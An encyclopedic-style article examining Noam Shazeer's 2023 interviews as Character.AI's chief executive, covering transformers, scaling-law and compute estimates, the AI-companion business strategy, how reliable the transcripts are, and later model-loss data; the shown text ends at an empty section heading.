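# Noam Shazeer's 2023 interviews as chief executive of Character.AI

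## The interviews, their hosts and the company

Noam Shazeer is an American computer scientist who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" with seven others. The 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots. In 2021 he left Google with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, and founded Character.AI, a company whose website let people write chatbot personas and talk to them. In 2023, as its chief executive, he gave at least six long recorded interviews, mostly on podcasts, about where the technology was going and what it was for. OpenAI has since hired him, as the technology news site Futurism reported.

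### From spelling correction to Meena

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, according to the episode notes for *Character.ai's Noam Shazeer*, from the Sunday Times podcast Times Tech. Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, asked him how he would build a spelling corrector, and he ended up writing Google's first good one, as he recalled in *Dig into the research breakthroughs behind ChatGPT*, from Aarthi and Sriram's Good Time Show. He also worked on ad targeting. In 2012 he moved to Google Brain, a research group working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal values. He said in *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), from the podcast No Priors, that he "utterly failed at a bunch of stuff" there for a few years. Around 2015 he turned to language models.

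A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text, or strictly the next token, which averages about three quarters of an English word. Shazeer's example is a sentence that breaks off after "the fat cat sat on the". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts the model's internal values to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, which is about 1.39 if the model gave "mat" one chance in four and 0.69 if it gave "mat" one in two. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token, and the web holds an enormous amount of text.

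A program produces conversation from a language model by feeding it the dialogue so far, picking a token from its predictions, adding that token to the text and repeating. Shazeer compared the process, on the Good Time Show, to "a really talented improvisational actor". The comparison also fits a weakness of these models. Training favours likely continuations whether or not they are true, so models sometimes state false or invented things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination.

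The language models of 2015 were mostly recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running summary, so each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer processes the whole sequence at once during training. Shazeer compares its central operation, attention, to a fuzzy lookup in a table with one entry for every word, which lets the model draw on any earlier word directly. Translation programs already used attention to refer to the English original while producing a French sentence. The new idea was to apply it to earlier words in the same text. The gain was mostly speed, because modern chips work best when they do many multiplications at once. Transformers therefore made better use of compute, the calculation used in training or running a model. Shazeer told No Priors that he joined the work after overhearing colleagues discuss it in the next cubicle.

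De Freitas had wanted to build chatbots since his childhood in Brazil. At Google he started one, Meena, as a side project in the 20 percent of working time that employees could spend as they liked. He recruited people to help in their spare time and begged colleagues for their allotments of Google's AI chips, so Shazeer noticed an unfamiliar project with 30 chip credits on the scoreboard. Shazeer joined, and the two moved Meena onto much larger models. It became popular inside Google, which renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Both men had left the company before LaMDA made the news in 2022, when a Google engineer came to believe that it was sentient.

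Google did not release the chatbot to the public while they were there. Fortune (2025) says that it reportedly refused to, and that the two men then left. Shazeer explained on No Priors that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and said he "would guess" it came down to how much they risk against how much they stand to gain. A few months later, in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he said without hedging that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". The word "ever" was already too strong, because Google had a public chatbot, Bard, running on LaMDA by March 2023.

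His second motive was to raise money for larger models. In the same conversation he said the biggest improvement available was scale, meaning spending a billion or a trillion dollars where people had been spending a million. Nobody would commit such sums without seeing a hugely valuable application, and he thought dialogue could be one.

### Character.AI in 2023

The founders started the company in 2021. Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, that it raised $150 million sixteen months later at a valuation of $1 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, led the investment. Its partner Sarah Wang announced the investment on 23 March in *Investing in Character.AI* (Wang, 2023) and wrote that users of the public beta had created 2.7 million characters in five months.

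A character is a chatbot persona, usually written by a user. Shazeer told No Priors that a name and a greeting were typically enough to create a character based on a famous figure, because the model had already learned from its training text how that figure talks; for an obscure figure, the user could add a sample conversation. Metz found Albert Einstein, the video game plumber Mario, about a dozen versions of Elon Musk, and "cheese". Many people used characters as AI companions, meaning friends, partners or confidants.

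The characters ran on a language model that the company had trained from scratch. Shazeer called Character.AI a full-stack company, meaning that it trained its own models and also built and ran the product on top of them, and he insisted on this description when interviewers took it for an entertainment app. It was very small for such a company, with 22 employees in April, 21 of them engineers. It had about 35 by the time of Axios HQ's *Character.AI CEO*, a write-up of an event that spring or summer. The phone app came out in May, along with a $10 monthly subscription that let users skip the queue when the servers were full. Shazeer told Metz that the subscription was "really just a baby step" as a source of revenue.

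### The interviews in order

20VC's *Spending $2M to Train a Single AI Model* (2023) and the a16z conversation with Wang are the two that go furthest into his plans. In order of publication, the 2023 interviews were these:

| Published | Interview | Who asked | Setting | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Good Time Show, episode 31 | Aarthi Ramamurthy, Sriram Krishnan | Podcast, over an hour | How transformers work; why Google turned so little of its research into products |
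| 23 or 24 February | Times Tech | Danny Fortson | Podcast, 40 minutes | His years at Google; virtual therapists; making money |
| 13 April | No Priors | Elad Gil, Sarah Guo | Podcast | The transformer, Meena, what people do with characters |
| 7 July | Metz, for Bloomberg | Rachel Metz | Print; interview in the company's Palo Alto office that spring | The business and its legal and social problems |
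| 10 August | Axios HQ, first episode of "AI HQ" | Roy Schwartz, Dylan Pearce | Event and podcast, 35 minutes | Future uses of language models |
| 31 August | 20VC | Harry Stebbings | Podcast | Model size against data; hallucination; effects on society |
| 25 September | Shazeer and Wang | Sarah Wang | On stage in San Francisco, 17 minutes | AI friends, scale, the world's supply of compute |

The Sunday Times' *Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023) is dated 24 February in one podcast directory and 23 February in a later legal citation. Axios HQ (2023) released its conversation as a podcast on 10 August, but the event took place earlier. The headcount of 35, up from 22 in April, suggests late spring or summer. The a16z talk took place in August, according to a16z's *AI Revolution*, and the firm published it a month later. Two compilation episodes from the end of September draw on the same San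 Francisco event and do not count as further interviews.

In both the 20VC episode and the a16z talk, which date from about the same weeks, Shazeer said the then-current model cost $2 million to train and compared the state of the field to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. The repetition is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it adds no independent support for the figure.

### Who was asking

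Two of the interviewers had invested in the company or represented investors. Gil opened the No Priors episode by saying that Character.AI had recently raised $150 million "from Andreessen Horowitz, myself and others". Wang's firm had led that round, and she had joined the board. In her announcement of the investment, she said there was "no better team" for the job and described her own relationship with an AI life coach on the site. She also promised "deeply personalized, superintelligent AI companions", nearly the same words De Freitas used when he described the company's aim to Metz.

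The hosts of Axios HQ's *AI HQ* also had business interests in the industry. *AI HQ* lists Schwartz as chief executive of Axios HQ, which sells AI-powered communication software, and Pearce as a partner at the investment firm Greycroft.

The investors who hosted No Priors asked Shazeer one hard question about technology. They said that the largest models were undertrained and that developers had used up the easily accessible text on the internet, and he had to offer an argument in reply. They moved on quickly from other subjects. When they asked their one question about safety, he answered that users should know the characters are fiction, and that the company had filters against pornography and against encouraging people to hurt themselves or others. They next asked whether Character.AI was a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do most intellectual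 work about as well as people. He said, "Sure, yeah." When a host asked how far off AGI was, Shazeer said it was pretty cool that AI could now do homework, and the host moved on to advice for founders.

Wang asked Shazeer whether he was afraid of AGI destroying the world, but only as the last round of a stage game in which a Character.AI imitation of him answered the same questions. Shazeer joked that the world needed a pause of about four months, until enough of Nvidia's H100 chips came online to train his next model. "I'll take that as a no," Wang said. She also asked why the company had not picked a narrower use and what it would do about rivals building on free models. These were fair questions for a board member, and the ones he was most ready to answer.

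Metz interviewed Shazeer without that relationship. She tried the product, which kept failing under load. She asked a clinical psychologist about a popular character named Psychologist and a law professor about copyright and impersonation, and printed their worries next to Shazeer's remarks. The friendlier podcasts contain far more of his reasoning than her article does, but the absence of an objection in them does not mean that none existed.

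### How far to trust the wording

Speech-recognition software produced the No Priors transcript. It spells Meena as "Mina" and renders the name of a colleague, probably the transformer co-author Jakob Uszkoreit, as "yakka". Those errors are harmless, but the missing speaker names matter more because the software sometimes ran questions and answers together. "Sure, yeah", for example, appears in the middle of a host's paragraph. "What a flex" and the remark after it that AGI is a side effect are a host's joke, though they look like a boast by Shazeer. A host also seems to have introduced the idea that hallucination is a feature in that conversation. Shazeer said he liked hallucinations, a host replied "It's also a feature", and he took up the idea, which he was arguing for himself by the end of August.

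There are two texts of the a16z talk, an edited one published by the firm and a fuller transcript of the recording, which circulates as a16z's *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023). The edited text leaves out Shazeer's complaint that Google "forcibly renamed" Meena "over some sort of social justice thing", and his statement that he was frustrated at not being able to launch there. It also drops a self-correction from his joke about the pause. In the fuller version he first says six months and then corrects himself to four, which makes it clear that he was mocking the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models.

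The edited text and the fuller transcript differ in two places that bear on what Shazeer believed. In the edited text, he asks what standard people hold a comic book to, which sounds like a defence of loose standards for AI friends. In the fuller transcript, Wang says this and Shazeer answers "Exactly". Asked about AGI destroying the world, Shazeer says "No" in the edited text and adds "Not yet", which would be a real concession. In the fuller transcript, he says "No, no. Yes," and then turns to the potential benefits. The fuller transcript is not reliable enough to rule out "Not yet", since it also has De Freitas building Meena as his "20th project" where the edited text has "20% project", so the wording needs to be checked against the recording.

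Most of the quotations from the 20VC interview come from Deciphr's *Spending $2M to Train a Single AI Model*, a machine-generated summary that misspells both Shazeer and Stebbings. One of them, "Not everything in the world is your responsibility", could be mistaken for a view about AI, but it comes from a passage about marriage and parenthood, and the summary does not name the speaker. A short official clip, 20VC's *Why is Character AI used by 20M people every day?* (2023), confirms the wording of Shazeer's important motto, "a billion users inventing a billion use cases". The clip was probably spliced together, because in it the motto answers a question about growth, while in the summary his answer to that question begins with the fact that the company had launched at all. The clip's transcript also attributes Stebbings's question, which includes the figure of 20 million users, to Shazeer,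 and the profile printed above the transcript then reports 20 million daily users as something Shazeer said. Quotations from this interview need checking against the audio before anyone relies on their exact wording.

Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long use of Character.AI, sued the company and its founders. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that Shazeer had "bragged on podcasts" that the product would "replace your mom". Her footnotes cite four of the 2023 interviews. Shazeer did make the remark more than once. When he made it to Metz, he introduced it as a joke and immediately added, "We don't want to replace anybody's mom." Garcia also cites the a16z talk for a claim that sexual abuse by chatbots is among the "product features". Neither text of the talk contains that phrase, and the feature Shazeer described there was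 that an AI friend makes things up. Garcia also quotes No Priors as saying that the founders wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can", which matches the transcript.

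## Why he expected models to keep getting smarter and cheaper

Shazeer's forecast began with chips. He told No Priors that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, works because it suits the hardware people have. Modern chips are good at multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, but the chip has to read only two million numbers and write one million. Chips do arithmetic far faster than they fetch numbers from memory, so they run most efficiently when they do many calculations for each number fetched. Shazeer said deep learning ran thousands of times faster than anything else.

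He had learned this partly from a mistake. He once thought sparse networks, which leave out most of the connections between units, would save work. "That was so wrong," he told 20VC. Leaving out connections saves multiplications, which are fast, but tends to scatter the remaining numbers around memory, where fetching them is slow.

### No wall in sight

Spending more money can improve a method that runs well on chips. Shazeer told No Priors that better training algorithms, model architectures, chips and quantization (storing numbers with fewer digits) would bring "factors of two". He expected scaling, by which he meant spending more on compute, to bring factors of 10, 100 and 1,000, because everyone had just realised how valuable the technology was. He did not know what would stop this progress. "I don't think anyone's seen a wall," he said in April. In August he repeated the point about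 the scaling laws, the measured patterns in which a model's error falls as its size, training data and compute grow.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published the best-known of these laws in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Let N be the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and D the number of training tokens. Their estimate of the average error per token was:

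error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many of each, it predicts about 1.81, which halves the distance to the floor of 1.69. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this improvement takes 100 times the compute. The predicted loss keeps falling as models and data grow, but each further step takes far more compute than the one before.

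The fact that nobody has seen scaling stop working is also limited evidence, since it covers only the model sizes that people have tried. Shazeer conceded this to Wang, saying it was impossible to predict the future. She said he was the third person to tell her he had seen no limit to the scaling laws, after Mira Murati of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three ran or helped run companies that needed investors to believe that scaling would keep working.

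He extended the argument from error to particular abilities. Wang asked about a recent finding that models were developing theory of mind, the understanding that other people's beliefs and wishes differ from one's own. "Just make the thing smarter," he answered, and it would have a better theory of mind. He thought it was one of the properties that emerge with scale. That claim goes beyond the scaling laws, which predict average error but not which abilities appear at which level. When OpenAI published its error figures in 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Shazeer may well have been right about theory of mind, but his evidence supported a more general claim.

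### Where the data would come from

Shazeer expected a lot of the core intelligence to come from text. He told No Priors that an image is worth a thousand words but takes a million pixels, so text is about a thousand times as dense.

The hosts objected that the internet's easily accessible text was used up. Shazeer answered that the need for data grows only with the square root of compute, because some of the extra compute goes into a bigger model and only the rest into training on more text. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so if the two grow in step, 100 times the compute needs only 10 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that growing both in step was close to the best use of compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it using about the same compute, with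 a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The hosts had this result in mind when they called the largest models undertrained.

Shazeer estimated that about 10 billion people each produce about 10,000 words a day. That makes 10^14 words, or about 130 trillion tokens. In February 2025 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, spoke of models trained on tens of trillions of tokens in a joint interview with Shazeer, according to one transcript (*Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, 2025). One day of human talk would therefore supply more tokens than a training set of that size.

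Most of that talk goes unrecorded, though, and much of it repeats what people said the day before. Shazeer expected many people to soon do much of their talking to AI systems, and he hoped the data would reach the models "in privacy preserving ways". By August 2023, Character.AI's users had sent more than 20 billion messages. If the average message had 20 words, that comes to 4 × 10^11 words, or what the world says in about six minutes by his estimate. He added that developers could probably generate more data with the AI itself, but did not say how well that would work.

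### One word a second for everyone

Shazeer did his best-known calculation on stage with Wang. He had just read that Nvidia would build another 1.5 million H100s, then its leading AI chip, and rounded the total up to two million. Each does about 10^15 operations a second, so together they do about 2 × 10^21. That is about 2.5 × 10^11 operations a second for each of 8 billion people.

A model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so each person would get 1.25 tokens a second, or a little under one word. "It's not that expensive," Shazeer said.

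He put the price of an operation at about $10^-18. A token from this model would then cost $0.0000002, and a million tokens $0.20. At the same price, an H100 doing 10^15 operations a second would cost $3.60 an hour, a plausible rent in 2023. Running all two million chips would cost about $63 billion a year, or $8 for each person on Earth.

Every figure assumes that the chips do nothing except answer people, at full speed, around the clock. But AI companies use much of their compute for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent to make its models more capable, and leaves 7 percent idle. If only 19 percent of the chips were serving customers, Shazeer's one word a second would become one word every five or six seconds.

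Memory is a harder problem. To write one token, a chip has to read the entire model from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, and an H100, rated at 3.35 terabytes a second, needs about 0.06 seconds to read it. In that time the chip could do the arithmetic for 300 tokens. (A model of this size needs several chips, but the ratio stays the same.) This hardly matters during training, because the model processes all the tokens of a text together. In conversation it writes them one at a time, as Shazeer pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025. A service can address this by answering hundreds of people at once, so that one reading of the model serves them all. A service for the whole world would have enough users to do this, so the memory problem weakens his estimate less than it would for a small company.

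Sharing one model among many users works less well when conversations are long. The model stores data on every token in its context window, and users cannot share this data the way they share the model. Shazeer said in 2025 that a word might take up 10 kilobytes. A conversation of a million tokens would then need 10 gigabytes, and 300 such conversations would need 15 times as much memory as the model itself. In 2023 he had told Wang that the memory bandwidth for remembering "a billion things about you" already existed, but by 2025 he was calling memory bandwidth the bottleneck.

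Use has been heading towards his figure. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that the company was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. That is one token every 16 seconds for each person on Earth at Google alone, although the count includes text that models read as well as text they write.

In 2025 Shazeer still assumed a cost of $10^-18 per operation, but now assumed a trillion operations per token, which makes a million tokens cost a dollar. He said a paperback costs about a dollar per 10,000 tokens, so talking to a language model was 100 times cheaper than reading a paperback. He also thought it was 10,000 times cheaper than a customer support agent and at least a million times cheaper than a software engineer. He concluded that developers should make answers more expensive and smarter. The price of an answer may therefore not fall with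 the price of a token, because developers can spend the savings on more computation.

### The $2 million model and its successor

The model that Character.AI was running in August 2023 had cost about $2 million in compute to train the previous summer. Shazeer told Wang that the company could probably repeat the training for $500,000. At his figure of $10^-18 per operation, $500,000 buys 5 × 10^23 operations, close to the 6 × 10^23 used to train Chinchilla, so his figures are at least consistent with a respectable model for 2022. He did not say how much of the fourfold saving came from cheaper chips and how much from better methods.

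He hoped to launch something "tens of IQ points smarter" ("tons of IQ points" in the fuller transcript) by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the company did, and nearly impossible to judge, since he named no benchmark and there is no agreed way to measure a language model's IQ.

Shazeer predicted that models would get massively better without any breakthroughs, simply as everyone scaled up. He said the field was at "a Wright Brothers first airplane kind of moment", with technology that already worked and was useful. He also expected breakthroughs, because so many scientists had started working in the field. When Wang asked whether another breakthrough on the level of the transformer was necessary, he said he did not know. On 20VC he said he expected notable developments within one to three years.

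### Model error from 2022 to 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released the kind of figures that companies had kept secret when Shazeer was giving his interviews. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This is the same logarithmic measure of error as in the scaling laws, averaged over many tokens, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Pachocki's figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists, convert back into a typical probability for the correct token:

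| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small changes in the last column go with very large changes in what a model can do. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. All three work at METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic's error has fallen as well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's curve two weeks after OpenAI's. The curve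 starts with the first Claude model of 2023 and ends with a sharp drop for an unreleased model of November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Shazeer was right that models would keep improving, but in the years just after his interviews they did so differently from how he had described. Mowshowitz points out that the prediction error of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from work done after a model had learned to predict text. Developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

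These methods did more than fill a gap. The research institute Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that models anyone can download improved at 52 percent of the normal pace even when they got no better at predicting text, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. He is not sure that the figure holds for the leading companies' models.

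Shazeer's 2023 argument was about training bigger models for longer. By February 2025 he had shifted his emphasis and predicted an "explosion" from letting models "think harder" when they answer. This still uses more compute, so it fits his general outlook, but it was a new technique that he had not counted on.

OpenAI's figures should be read with some caution because they come from a fixed set of the company's own program code, which Mowshowitz notes is small, and from models that split text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without that, the figures confirm that models kept improving but don't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

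### Algorithms against money

Shazeer's split between factors of two and factors of 1,000, with the large factors coming from money, has held up least well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI's own account of the work, the researchers put models on a common capability scale and used data on training compute to separate the gains from extra compute from the gains from better software. Sixfold a year compounds to 216 over three years. At that rate, matching a $2 million model would cost about $9,000 three years later, even if chip prices didn't fall. That weakens his claim about money but supports his prediction that what the largest companies could do in 2023 would be possible in a garage a few years later.

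People who build the models say much the same. Dean, speaking alongside Shazeer in 2025, said that algorithmic improvements drove the progress between generations as much as hardware and scale, and perhaps more. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though the commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. At Shazeer's price, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. In a conversation that Wang (2023) quoted in *What Builders Talk About When They Talk About AI*, Amodei gave the same figure for the most expensive models of 2023 and said he expected the cost to reach several billion dollars,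 perhaps $10 billion, by 2025.

Shazeer has a partial defence because factors of two multiply. Eight of them make 256, more than Ho and colleagues' three-year figure, and the fall from $2 million to $500,000 already amounted to two of them in a single year. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, saying that successive doublings in hardware and software combine to produce a hundredfold gain. On this reading, Shazeer was right about the size of each improvement but wrong about how quickly they would accumulate.

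The larger problem is that gains from better algorithms and gains from scale are hard to separate. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help more as models grow. His example is mixture of experts, a design Shazeer helped invent that sends each token through only a few of a model's many parts. With made-up numbers, he supposes that it saves about 10 percent in a small training run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Whether to credit such a gain to the algorithm or to the scale is partly a matter of convention. The same is true of the transformer, since much of its advantage was that it could use more chips.

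Money also pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can therefore spend billions on chips, keep each training run fairly cheap, and get most of its progress from algorithms it could not have found without the chips. Shazeer expected spending to drive progress, and it probably did, but much of the effect seems to have come through research rather than ever larger training runs.

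He also told Wang he could not imagine the technology failing "to build on itself". There is now some evidence for this. AP (2026), citing an analysis by METR, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

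### Asking a model how to cure cancer

Shazeer told No Priors that he wanted a model that could invent a solution when he asked it how to cure cancer. Medicine was his main example of why he worked on AI. He thought that people were dying of things technology could fix, and that better AI was the quickest way to fix them. He told Wang that the cancer question seemed "a few years away for now".

Models have got better at mathematics. OpenAI said in a November 2026 post, which overfeed.news summarised, that one of its models, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, had started producing groundbreaking results in the field.

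No model had produced a cure for cancer by December 2026. Cancer is many diseases, and showing that a treatment works in patients takes years of laboratory work and trials, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof within days. Even if a model proposed an effective treatment for some cancer today, nobody would know yet that it worked, and a smarter model would shorten only part of the wait.

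## AI friends and in-house models as a route to general intelligence

Shazeer planned to start with chatbots that people talk to for fun and work towards a model that could help cure diseases. He explained the plan in pieces, mostly to No Priors in April 2023 and to Wang in August. A hugely valuable product would fund larger models, and an AI friend was the product a small company could launch soonest. A smarter model would make a better friend, so the company would have to keep improving its AI. Better AI would then speed up medicine and other sciences. He saw this as the way to build a company that was "both AGI first and product first".

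### Why a friend came before a doctor

Shazeer saw coding and dialogue as the two candidates for a valuable product. He told Wang that coding looked "super useful", but that dialogue was "the world's number one pastime". A chatbot doctor would be slow to launch because its makers would have to be extremely careful about false information. An AI friend could launch quickly because it was "just entertainment", and he called its tendency to make things up "a feature".

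He had a point, because the harm a hallucination does depends on what the user does with it. An invented drug dose can kill a patient, but someone who asks for a pirate story wants the model to make things up. A company that sells stories can therefore launch with a model that is too unreliable for a hospital. Shazeer wanted to launch immediately and "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

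He also saw a large market in entertainment, which he put at about $2 trillion a year. He said its "dirty secret" was that it consists of imaginary friends who don't know you exist. Such one-sided bonds with celebrities or fictional figures are usually called parasocial relationships. He told No Priors that a fan competing with a thousand others in an online streamer's chat might get one reply an hour, whereas a character answers every message. He also thought billions of people were lonely, and he called this a cool first use case for AGI.

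But users decided for themselves whether a conversation was entertainment. Shazeer advised anyone who wanted facts to look them up somewhere reliable. In the same interview, he said that many people came to the site because they were lonely or troubled, and that somebody might post that a video game character was their new therapist. A user who asks that character whether to stop taking a medicine needs a correct answer, even if the site calls itself entertainment. The company was therefore already doing some of a doctor's work without the care he said would slow a doctor down. Families of teenagers later sued over conversations that went well beyond entertainment.

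### Many characters and a longer memory

Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant each present one persona to the whole world, and a persona that has to please everybody ends up boring. Shazeer told No Priors that people expect such a persona to have consistent likes and dislikes and never to offend anyone. He compared it to being the Queen of England, and recalled that broccoli farmers were angry when the first President Bush said he didn't like broccoli.

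His solution was to let users invent as many personas as they liked. A rude character bothers only the people who choose to talk to it, and users know roughly what to expect from a person they can picture. This kind of personalisation takes few extra resources because the same model plays every character, and only the short description and sample dialogue placed before the conversation change.

Memory was harder because the context window in August 2023 held only a few thousand tokens. Shazeer told Wang that this meant "your lifelong friend remembers what happened for the last half hour". People who used the site on a given day spent about two hours there on average, and a character would have forgotten the first hour and a half of an unbroken session that long. Users wanted their virtual friends to remember them, and Shazeer said memory was one of the things the company most wanted to work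 on.

Shazeer wanted a friend that knew "a billion things about you". He surely meant the number loosely. At his own estimate of 10,000 words a day, a person would need about 200 years to say a billion tokens. At the 10 kilobytes a token he mentioned in 2025, keeping a billion tokens in a context window would take 10 terabytes, the memory of 125 H100 chips. Renting those at $3.60 an hour each would cost $450 an hour for one user.

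The same billion tokens stored as ordinary text would fit on a cheap memory stick. A service can store old conversations as text, search them when the user writes, and put only the relevant passages into the context window. That saves nearly all the cost, but the AI friend can then draw only on the old passages the search finds.

### One general model

Wang said her firm saw start-ups training models for a single use, such as mental health or education, and asked why Character.AI had not done the same. Shazeer answered that the more a company focuses on one use, the more it is tempted to write special rules that do not generalise. He had seen this happen at Google, where some of the chatbots that failed relied on hand-written rules, while De Freitas's succeeded. For example, a script for calming an anxious user may improve a therapy product, but it does not make the model better at physics.

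He also thought users did not want narrow products. People moved between role-play, advice and companionship in the same conversation. When a No Priors host suggested customer service bots, Shazeer said they would be fun to launch, but people would just stay on customer service all day.

This part of his argument has held up well. The language models that now do research mathematics at OpenAI and Anthropic also write code and hold conversations, and their makers did not build them for mathematics alone. This does not show that a company must sell AI friends to build a general model. A company that makes a general assistant has the same reason to avoid special rules, and its users notice wrong answers sooner than users of an AI friend would.

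### The case for building in-house

Shazeer gave Wang three reasons for Character.AI to be a full-stack company. Engineers could "mess with every layer", so they could change something at the beginning if it was going to cause trouble at the end. Users' conversations provided feedback for improving the model. And many of the staff had invented the methods, "so of course we're going to do a full stack company".

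Control over every layer can be very valuable. For example, the memory used by each token of a conversation depends on the model's design, and multi-query attention, a design Shazeer published in 2019, reduces it considerably. A company that trains its own model can build in such a change from the start, while one that takes a finished model has much less freedom to alter it.

The feedback argument impressed investors. Wang wrote in March 2023 that apps with control of their models and of the customer relationship had "a tremendous opportunity to generate market value". But a company can use feedback without training a model from scratch, by adjusting somebody else's model to suit what its users like.

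On stage, Wang raised the alternative of fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original training cost. Other start-ups were doing this for chat with LLaMA, a family of language models Meta had released. Shazeer replied with the reasons above and did not compare the two approaches on cost or quality. His remark about staff explains why they enjoyed working there, but not why a user would prefer the result.

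Shazeer's forecast that someone in a garage would catch up with the largest companies of 2023 within a few years weakens his case for training models in-house. If he was right, a company that trains its own models can stay ahead of the free ones only by spending at roughly the leaders' pace. He expected revenue from the AI friends to fund that spending.

### How smart a friend has to be

Shazeer's plan depended on users wanting an ever smarter friend. He told No Priors that the biggest factor in the product's quality was "how smart the thing's gonna be". But earlier in the interview he had said that emotional support, its most important use, probably didn't need much intelligence, because a dog is great at it and has "pretty lousy linguistic capabilities".

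The two remarks can both be true. Comforting somebody may take little intelligence, while keeping a long plot consistent, getting a joke or giving good advice takes more. But for the plan to work, users would have to notice improvements, and pay for them, long after the model had become enjoyable to talk to. Some improvements, such as the ability to prove theorems, may not make it any more enjoyable.

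Some evidence comes from Character.AI's rival Chai, which deployed its first in-house model, with 6 billion parameters, in February 2023 because open models no longer met its users' requirements. The company wanted a model adapted "for social and engagement purposes" and reported a 10 percent gain in engagement. A 6-billion-parameter model needs about a seventeenth of the arithmetic per token of the 100-billion-parameter model in Shazeer's calculation for Wang. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Chai's founder William Beauchamp, described making a chatbot both smart and funny by sending half of the requests to a smart model and half to a funny one. The podcast considered the recommender system, the software that picks what each user gets, even more important.

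Chai says its revenue reached $70 million a year in 2026. The company's history supports Shazeer's view that a companion company benefits from shaping its own models. It less strongly supports the claim that such a company has to push towards AGI, because Chai tuned its models for engagement, which can rise without the models becoming more intelligent.

Even if a product depends on intelligence, the company only needs to obtain a smart model, not necessarily to train one. In 2021 nobody was selling or giving away a chatbot as good as the one Shazeer and De Freitas had built at Google, so they had to train their own. Once other companies offered good models, Character.AI could improve its product by using one of theirs.

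### The Google deal and the end of in-house training

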